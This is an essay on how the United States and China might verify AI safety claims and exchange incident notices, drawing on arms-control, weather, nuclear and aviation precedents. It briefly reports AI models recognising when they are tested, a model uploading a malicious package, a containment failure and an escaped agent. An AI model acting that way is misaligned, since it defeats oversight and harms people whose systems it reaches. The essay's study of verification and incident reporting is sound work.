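| Monitoring of computing use | How much work the monitored chips did | Numbers of chips, timing of work, breakdowns | Usage logs are feasible; proof from the chips themselves is at an early stage |
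| National intelligence | That large data centres exist, and sometimes what people inside them know | Whatever the spies find, without the owner's consent | Long established, but its success with AI is secret |

The simplest way to check a rival's test result is to repeat the test, as CAISI did with two of Z.ai's published scores before running its own tests on GLM-5.2. Repeating a test is better at confirming an ability than at ruling one out, so a rival's statement that its model is dangerous is easier to confirm than a statement that its model is safe. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or it may have recognised the test, which Bengio and colleagues say models now do more often.

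Repeating a test also requires access to the model, which a company will rarely give a rival before release. An audit backed by a mathematical proof would avoid the need for access. Suppose Moonshot says that an unreleased model scored 20 per cent on a hacking test. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It would then run the test and produce a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the answers behind the score. If Moonshot used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, Washington could check the result without seeing the weights.

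Bucknall and colleagues suggest that such audits might also confirm claims about a model's training data, such as those in the dispute over distillation. But a correct proof about one model does not show that the company has no stronger model, or that its customers use the one it tested. The proof also cannot make a poor test informative. Formal verification, a more ambitious approach, aims to prove that a system will always follow a written specification. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues judged it severely underdeveloped and inadequate for language models.

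In a protected computing environment, the company would load its encrypted model and the foreign tester would load encrypted questions. The machine would decrypt both inside a sealed part of the processor and release only the score. CAISI could then test an unreleased Chinese model on its private PortBench questions without showing Beijing the questions or receiving the model's weights. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that such environments can keep test data private.

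But both sides would have to trust the processor, and Beijing might not trust an American one. Releasing only the score would also hide mistakes in the test. In the international exercise on hacking, models ran into faults in the simulated computers in 13 to 40 per cent of the failed tasks. The testers found these faults by looking at what the models had done. A tester who saw only the score would have mistaken some of them for weakness in the model.

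Monitoring computing use concerns a different sort of claim, such as a promise not to train a model above a certain size. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every very large training run in advance. Large runs need thousands of chips, a lot of power and cooling, and buildings that are hard to hide. Data centres could keep tamper-evident logs of how they used their chips, and later the chips themselves might produce cryptographic proof of that use. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues called the methods for such proof "nascent". In August 2026, Daley still considered it conjecture that monitoring could keep a data centre's other secrets safe from a hostile state.

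The amount of computing is also an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms let a company train the same model with fewer chips, and a finished model can often do more if it has longer to reason. A company could also split a run among several firms or countries. The logs might not settle even a simple claim like OpenAI's about its September pause in training. The same chips can serve customers or train smaller models, so a data centre could be busy whether or not the pause was real.

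A government can gather intelligence on a rival without the rival's permission. Coe and Vaynman show that such intelligence was enough to check compliance with the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited large warships and had no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their progress. Satellites can similarly photograph a new data centre, but they cannot detect an escaped AI agent or the result of a virology test, and a copy of a model's weights fits on equipment small enough to carry. A spy inside a company might report such things, but using the report to accuse the rival could expose the spy.

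### When checking reveals too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of problem explains why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons. An agreement has to let each side see enough to detect cheating, but inspectors who see that much may also learn where the other side is weak. A state will refuse an agreement that leaves it more vulnerable to attack.

Their model makes the need for detection precise. Suppose that a state has agreed not to build a weapon but could try to build it secretly. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, in which case everyone soon knows about it. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability *d*. Exposure loses the state *R*, the reward it gets for keeping the agreement, while a successful weapon gains it *G*. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the state will keep its promise if

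[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *pG* − *k*

With the illustrative values *p* = 0.1, *R* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, the right-hand side is 5. If spies and satellites detect 20 per cent of failed attempts, the left-hand side is 2.8, so a state gains by cheating. The agreement holds once detection reaches about 44 per cent. Inspectors might raise it that far, but they could also learn other things about the state they inspect. If inspections thorough enough to reach that rate would reveal more than the state can accept, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

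Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it no longer had the weapons the inspectors were looking for. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the information to overthrow him. He had some reason to fear this, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. A Chinese or American laboratory that refuses to admit foreign testers may likewise be protecting trade secrets rather than hiding something dangerous.

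AI data centres look like a hard case for inspection because the same building may train a commercial chatbot and analyse intelligence for an army. Daley points out that a series of seemingly harmless usage reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. AI makes such deductions easier. The US Air Force needed months of weather maps to find the hidden Soviet stations, and a modern model might make similar deductions from a data centre's logs far sooner. Better monitoring can therefore make the monitored side less willing to share.

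The record of nuclear inspections is much more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* finds no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying nonproliferation agreements, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. In the arsenal treaties, each state reported its own weapons and the other checked the reports with satellites, radar and inspections that mostly involved simple measurement. But if Coe and Vaynman are right, states sign only agreements they can check safely. The good record would then be weak evidence about agreements they never signed, which may be the better comparison for AI.

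Politics also affects how much checking is enough. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the part of the ban that would have required inspections.

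### The Joint Verification Experiment

Engineers can sometimes reduce the conflict between checking and secrecy. Coe and Vaynman give an example from the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. The negotiators settled for less access, and the Americans devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing any technical details of the permitted ones.

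The two governments took this approach further with underground nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited these to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which estimated the size of an explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance.

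In 1987 specialists from Soviet and American weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they proposed to settle the dispute with an experiment in which each country would explode a bomb at its own test site and both would measure it there. Soviet and American technicians began working together in Nevada in April 1988, at a site that the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* called one of the most sensitive US defence facilities. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August, and the second on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) says that the scientists would also discuss the results of both tests.

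On the day of the second test, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive and that Moscow should now accept its routine use. That statement, also held by the Reagan Library (1988), is weak evidence about the method, because the Americans were promoting it and had barely begun to study the second explosion. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* provides better evidence, recounting that the comparison let the two sides agree on rules for checking the treaty, which came into force in 1990.

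The scientists found a way to measure one number, the size of the explosion, without learning how the bomb worked, though the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe remained. Their task was easier than checking an AI model because an explosion happens at a known moment and has one physical size. They also had a signed treaty to work from, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted it to succeed.

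Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent and argue that verification is one of the better subjects for rivals to research together. Verification methods need not reveal anything the two sides don't already know, and they seldom make a model more capable. Each government would also trust a tool more if its own engineers had helped build it. The main danger is a backdoor that later lets one side fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to look for flaws. Some of the work would still be sensitive, because getting proof from the chips could require detailed knowledge of their design, which the United States is trying to keep from China.

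A similar experiment for AI could begin with an open-weight model whose scores both governments already know. Chinese and American engineers would test it inside a protected environment and check whether the scores matched. Each team would then try to steal the other's questions or fake a result. The engineers would learn how the equipment could fail before either government had to risk an unreleased model or a secret test.

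Daley recommends this kind of joint testing before the two governments settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists spent about two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. AI changes too quickly for that, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests that engineers can revise as they learn. Washington and Beijing would still each have to decide how much doubt to accept.

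### What is useful without proof

Some information is worth having even if the receiver cannot check it. Suppose Washington warns Beijing that a package in a public repository contains malicious code. Searching China's computers for the package would cost 1 million dollars, and leaving it there would cost 50 million if the warning is true. Beijing should search if it thinks the warning is more than 2 per cent likely to be true, since 2 per cent of 50 million is 1 million. It does not need to trust Washington very much, and the search will show whether the package is there.

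Suppose instead that Washington assures Beijing that there is no such package. If Beijing believes this, it saves the 1 million dollars but loses 50 million if the assurance is false, so it should rely on the assurance only if it is more than 98 per cent sure that it is true. An unverified assurance is therefore close to worthless, even though an unverified warning is worth acting on with the same sums at stake.

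A repair, like a warning, can usually be checked. Chinese engineers can read the code that fixes a database program, try it on a spare machine and reject it if they find a backdoor. They can check advice to change a setting in the same way. They have nothing similar to test when a rival gives an assurance of restraint, such as a promise to stop a training run or a statement that a new model cannot help to make weapons. Such an assurance is useful only if it can be checked with one of the methods in the table, most of which are not ready.

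Some warnings are expensive to act on. If Beijing warned American companies that a common training method was dangerous and urged them to stop using it for two weeks, the pause might cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. They would need much better evidence than for a search, particularly since a rival could profit from their delay. The sender could make such a warning more credible by describing an experiment that the companies could repeat on their own models.

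The sample notice in the previous section contained a warning, the name of the malicious package, and an assurance, Washington's statement that it had not ordered the intrusion. Beijing could not check the assurance directly, but its timing would help a little in judging whether it was true. A government that had ordered an attack would have little reason to alert the victim and explain how to stop it, so a denial is more believable if it arrives before Beijing has noticed the intrusion than if it arrives after Beijing has complained.

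## What kind of institution could carry the exchange

An unproven warning can be worth acting on, but only if it reaches an official who can act on it. In the weather exchange, every forecaster knows which office in another country sends the readings, and the WMO maintains the rules that all these offices follow. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up would connect only their two governments, with no organisation like the WMO behind it.

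### How the WMO makes decisions

Under the WMO's convention, each member's permanent representative should be the director of its weather service. The person who votes for a new observing code in Geneva therefore usually runs the office that will have to use it. Each member has one vote in the congress that sets the organisation's policy. Eos (2023) reports that nearly every state belongs, including Iran and North Korea, and that together the members contributed almost $74 million in 2021, each according to its means.

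In practice the WMO's members try to reach consensus, and some have more influence than others. Blum, who attended the 2015 congress, called the United States "the 800-pound gorilla in the room". Zillman, a former WMO president, said that consensus often requires wording vague enough for everybody to accept. The WMO can only "urge and cajole" its members, in Edwards' words.

Equal votes suit weather because every country has some weather to report. Even Russia, which had the most balloon stations in 2015, had only about 14 per cent of the world's total. AI is far more concentrated. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Under the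 WMO's rules, the two countries would together have about 1 per cent of the votes. Computing power is only a rough guide to who knows most about AI's dangers, but neither government is likely to let other countries outvote it on what it must disclose.

Fixed formats would be easier to copy, since agreeing on what an incident notice should contain gives away no secrets. In their IAPS proposal for an incident channel, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh suggest starting from existing templates, such as the one for AI incidents from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Agreeing on levels of danger is harder. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires US agencies to develop a test of models' hacking abilities, and both the test and its threshold will be secret. American officials could then tell Beijing that a model had crossed the threshold, but not what that meant.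 China's cybersecurity standards committee published its grading of AI risks in September 2025, so a common scale might have to start from the Chinese document.

The WMO can function with weak enforcement because other members notice missing readings within weeks. An AI institution would probably have to accept equally weak enforcement, but this would harm it more, because other members could not easily tell whether a government that reported no accidents had had none or was withholding them.

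### No weather service for AI

A weather service owns its readings and can send them abroad without asking a company's permission. Most knowledge of what advanced AI can do belongs to companies, and the government agencies that understand the technology best have little power. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and argues that it may hold up US-China cooperation sooner than mistrust. To cooperate seriously, a government has to test models, judge what they mean for national security, weigh the effects on industry, negotiate abroad and get decisions from its leaders. Neither country has a single agency that does all of this.

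In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI all let it examine their models, but their participation is voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers since April 2024, in a Top Secret setting. The NSA has more influence than either, but Chinese engineers would have good reason not to share information with an American spy agency.

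CAISSI's recent history would also make a foreign partner hesitate. In April 2026, when it was still called CAISI, the White House pushed out its new head after four days. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing test results while they carried out the executive order, though it was publishing again in July. Zillman, by contrast, could look back on 30 years in the WMO.

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has more power than CAISI. Developers of large language models must undergo its security assessments, so it can demand some of what CAISI can only request. But China has no agency that specialises in testing the most advanced models. The nearest counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 as a network of existing institutes. Some members test models, but the network itself does not.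 One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner. The foreign ministry speaks for China in international talks, but it lacks the engineers to assess a model and the rank to direct the ministries that could.

The first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, ran into this problem, although accounts differ on who lacked the expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats and political officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society says that both delegations lacked the expertise. Both accounts refer to the American delegation led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Both men worked on technology policy, so they were probably more familiar with the subject than officials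 from the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, but neither man's job involved testing models.

The accounts even differ on what the talks were about. MacCarthy and Schonander remember them as covering military uses of AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes a discussion of AI risks and global governance.

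One meeting is weak evidence that the mismatch caused the drift. China had been complaining about American chip controls for more than a year and would probably have raised them with any delegation. The talks also led to some agreement. Six months later in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then closed when the American administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on the channel's dependence on diplomats and White House staff, with no technical institution behind them. That is plausible, because weather services keep exchanging data whoever is president, but a new president could also have closed a channel staffed by engineers.

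The weather exchange also once had a gap between expertise and authority. The IMO's directors knew their subject but could not commit their governments, yet they exchanged readings for decades. Experts without authority can therefore run a technical exchange, though rather poorly, but they could not enforce limits on what companies build.

### What the exchange would be for

American analysts disagree about what talks with China should achieve, and each aim needs a different kind of institution. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings at which government engineers compare their methods for testing models and reducing the dangers. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Under this approach, each government would adopt a practice because it found it useful, and neither would demand anything in return. CAISI might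 explain how it detects when a model has recognised that it is being tested, and Chinese testers could use the method or ignore it.

An earlier article by MacCarthy and Schonander, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), points to American and Soviet cooperation on ways to monitor weapons. The precedent fits their proposal imperfectly because the superpowers developed those methods mostly to check compliance with treaties, the kind of bargain MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

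Paul Triolo, the industry analyst, thinks the talks could produce a crisis-management mechanism, with red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biological threats, military escalation and the theft of models. Engineers could help draft these red lines, but only officials with authority could promise to respect them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go further and seek agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Such agreements would need both officials with that authority and a reliable way to check compliance. McGuire also wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead, so Beijing has reason to see any proposed limit as another way of holding China back.

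In 2015 the US and Chinese governments agreed on a red line: neither would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent. A red line against "malicious" uses of AI would have the same weakness.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also polled two groups on twelve possible topics for the talks. One group was seven people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues, and the other was six people who worked on unofficial dialogues about AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about almost every topic. Thirteen people, found largely through one diplomat's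 contacts, are not a representative sample of their professions, but it is telling that those who had negotiated with Beijing were more pessimistic. The former officials' choice of software repair fits the Log4j case, in which both countries needed the same fix.

The two governments have chosen modest aims so far. The Straits Times reported that Bessent outlined a testing exchange and an alert line in November. This plan combines MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal with the least demanding part of Triolo's mechanism.

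For aims this modest, Asia Society's explanation seems to me too generous to politicians.

The United States and China already have people who test models and could compare methods without a new agency. Asia Society notes that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, even when both attended the same conferences. A shortage of capable agencies would matter much more for setting red lines or mutual constraints than for comparing methods.

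### Chinese terms

Chinese experts mostly favour an exchange, on certain conditions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, proposes starting with emergency contact points in each country's relevant agencies and a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She also writes of an expertise-authority gap, but she means the distance between governments and the companies and universities that understand the technology. She writes that bridging it will take stronger government capacity and more regular channels between policymakers and technical experts. She adds that scientists need places to meet, perhaps in third countries, where taking part will not lead to them being denied a visa later.

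Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But in November, Washington's rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead, so such measures do not always stop leaders from talking, though they may make it harder for officials to share anything afterwards.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets three conditions for the exchange, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It must be mutual, and China will not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defined alone. It must be limited to serious dangers, so that safety does not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific contacts. It must also leave room for developing countries. Sun likewise says cooperation should not turn into a "G2"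 where two powers decide for everyone.

The last condition conflicts with American proposals for a channel between two governments. A compromise might be to keep urgent notices bilateral and write the definitions and test methods in a larger group. None of these experts speaks for the Chinese government, but it has put a good deal of effort into a new organisation for developing countries, which suggests it has a similar preference.

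### Five possible homes

| Option | Members | Host | Content | Exposure to political shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk and Incident Dialogue | United States and China | The two governments | Definitions, routine information, notices, reviews of incidents | High, since either side can cancel |
| Network of testing institutes | Ten now, with China as a possible eleventh | Britain coordinates | Test methods and joint tests | Moderate, since others could carry on after a quarrel |
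| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, 193 states in the dialogue | United Nations | Published evidence and general debate | Low, but the mandates are short |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, without the United States | China, in Shanghai | Development, training and governance | Low among members, but no link to Washington |
| Informal expert dialogues | Researchers and former officials | Universities and think tanks | Terms, risks and proposals | Fairly low, though visas and sanctions can interfere |

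Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, offer the fullest design for a bilateral body. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, some of them military. Including companies, which hold most of the information, is an advantage over the WMO's structure. Elmgren and Koh's earlier proposal kept the channel civilian.

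Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The talks did not prevent the collision near Hainan in 2001, but the two sides discussed it at a special meeting in Guam that September. Chinese officers stayed away from a meeting in December 2020 after a dispute over the agenda. Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024. Talks of this kind can evidently recover, but these were suspended for 20 months when relations were at their worst.

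An incident notice may be most needed in such a period, so it would be safer to put notices under a separate agreement that survives if either side cancels the meetings. Russia's conduct offers some support for this. In February 2023 it suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, but said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The State Department runs the American end of the channel for those notices, which is one reason Elmgren and Koh would have it run the AI channel too.

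The network of testing institutes already does the work closest to the WMO's, since its members try out common methods and write guidance. If China were admitted, it would be unclear who should represent it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models but cannot speak for the government, and the foreign ministry has the opposite problem. China could observe one exercise before becoming a member, since the People's Republic seems to have shared weather data long before it took its seat in the WMO. Washington would probably object to a Chinese member, given CAISSI's new duty to assess "adversary" systems.

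The UN has the widest membership. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the United States sent a White House adviser to speak. Tanner and colleagues report that, before the meeting, governments ranked training and other help for poorer countries first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel that informs it has a three-year mandate. The panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the evidence. The panel could help governments agree on what the dangers are, but its annual report would come too late to warn them about an escaped AI agent.

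China's own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has moved quickly. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them. By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua. China's foreign ministry said then that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

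WAICO's stated aims include making AI safe, but the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) does not mention incident notices or shared tests. The WMO also trained people in poor countries, and in return its donors got readings from places with few weather stations. WAICO's members could offer something similar, because many use Chinese models and may see failures before Beijing does. Washington would still hear of these failures only if a member told it. Kazakhstan could do so, since it helped found WAICO and has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and AI supply chains.

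Informal dialogues have lasted longest. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's security centre have held 14 rounds since October 2019 and published three reports on AI terms. MacCarthy and Schonander credit these talks with preparing the ground for Geneva. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, April 2026) describes six days of meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about loss of control over AI. Such groups can work out a definition before officials have to defend it in public. But they know only what companies and governments choose to tell them, and nobody would call them in an emergency to find out whether an attack was deliberate.

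### Models from nuclear power and aviation

The WMO handles a constant flow of similar readings. AI incidents are rarer and more embarrassing, so accident-reporting systems may be a closer match.

| System | What triggers a report | Who takes part | Record | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | More than 120 states, including the United States, Russia and China | Japan kept the UN's nuclear agency informed from the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011 | No state admitted to a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 |
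| International reporting system for nuclear plants | An event with a safety lesson for other plants | More than 30 countries with nuclear power | About 80 reports a year in the 2010s | Plants do not always act on the lessons |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | Anything that a pilot, controller or mechanic thinks unsafe | Individuals, who report in confidence | More than two million reports | Officials can overlook a pattern in the reports |

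The nuclear convention is the best model for urgent notices. Governments wrote it within months of the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986. Moscow admitted the explosion only two days later, after detectors at a Swedish power plant had picked up the fallout. The convention requires a state to tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where after an accident, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each party names a contact point that is available at all hours. The WMO is also a party, because predicting where fallout will go requires a wind forecast.

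Its trigger would also suit AI. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to a public repository could reach programmers in any country, so it would require a notice. OpenAI's containment failure in September would require one only if the model had got into someone else's systems.

The convention depends on honesty as much as an AI channel would. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. The IAEA asked its members whether they had had an accident, and none said they had. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report even if the plant was the source. Europeans at least knew that something had happened, which they might not know after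 an AI accident.

The reporting system for nuclear plants handles less urgent lessons. National coordinators, usually from the regulator, send reports to a database that the IAEA runs with an agency of the OECD, and only participants can read the full reports. Confidentiality makes it easier to report frankly, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the reports. In December 1999 a storm flooded safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France. French officials described the event to foreign colleagues, yet in 2011 Fukushima's backup generators were still in places that a tsunami could flood.

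Nuclear companies also have their own association, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which Western and Soviet operators founded in Moscow in 1989. Its members inspect one another's plants and keep the findings confidential. AI companies would find this harder. Moonshot and Anthropic compete for customers, which power stations in Ukraine and Ohio did not, and American officials accuse Moonshot of copying American models.

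Aviation's confidential reporting system began after a similar failure to pass on a warning. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report near misses, but few trusted the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for most accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days.

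An AI version would need an organization to collect incident reports that neither regulates the companies nor competes with them. CAISI would be a doubtful choice because it also promotes American AI. Each country could instead have its own collector, and the two collectors could swap lists of near misses every month. Aviation already does roughly this, with confidential reporting systems in about a dozen countries, including China and the United States, exchanging safety information through an informal group.

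Reports make people safer only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records showing that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around the same airport more than 15,000 times in roughly the previous three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on the pattern. Two AI agencies that swapped lists every month would need staff to read them and the power to ask a company for changes.

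Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA receives reports from many thousands of people, but four companies account for the ten or so AI incidents of 2026. Anthropic alone accounts for about half, so a Chinese reader could often guess which company a report came from. The collectors could delay the reports and combine several incidents into one lesson, such as a warning to check that test machines have no internet connection. The Chinese government would not get the dates and details, but a Chinese laboratory could check its own machines immediately.
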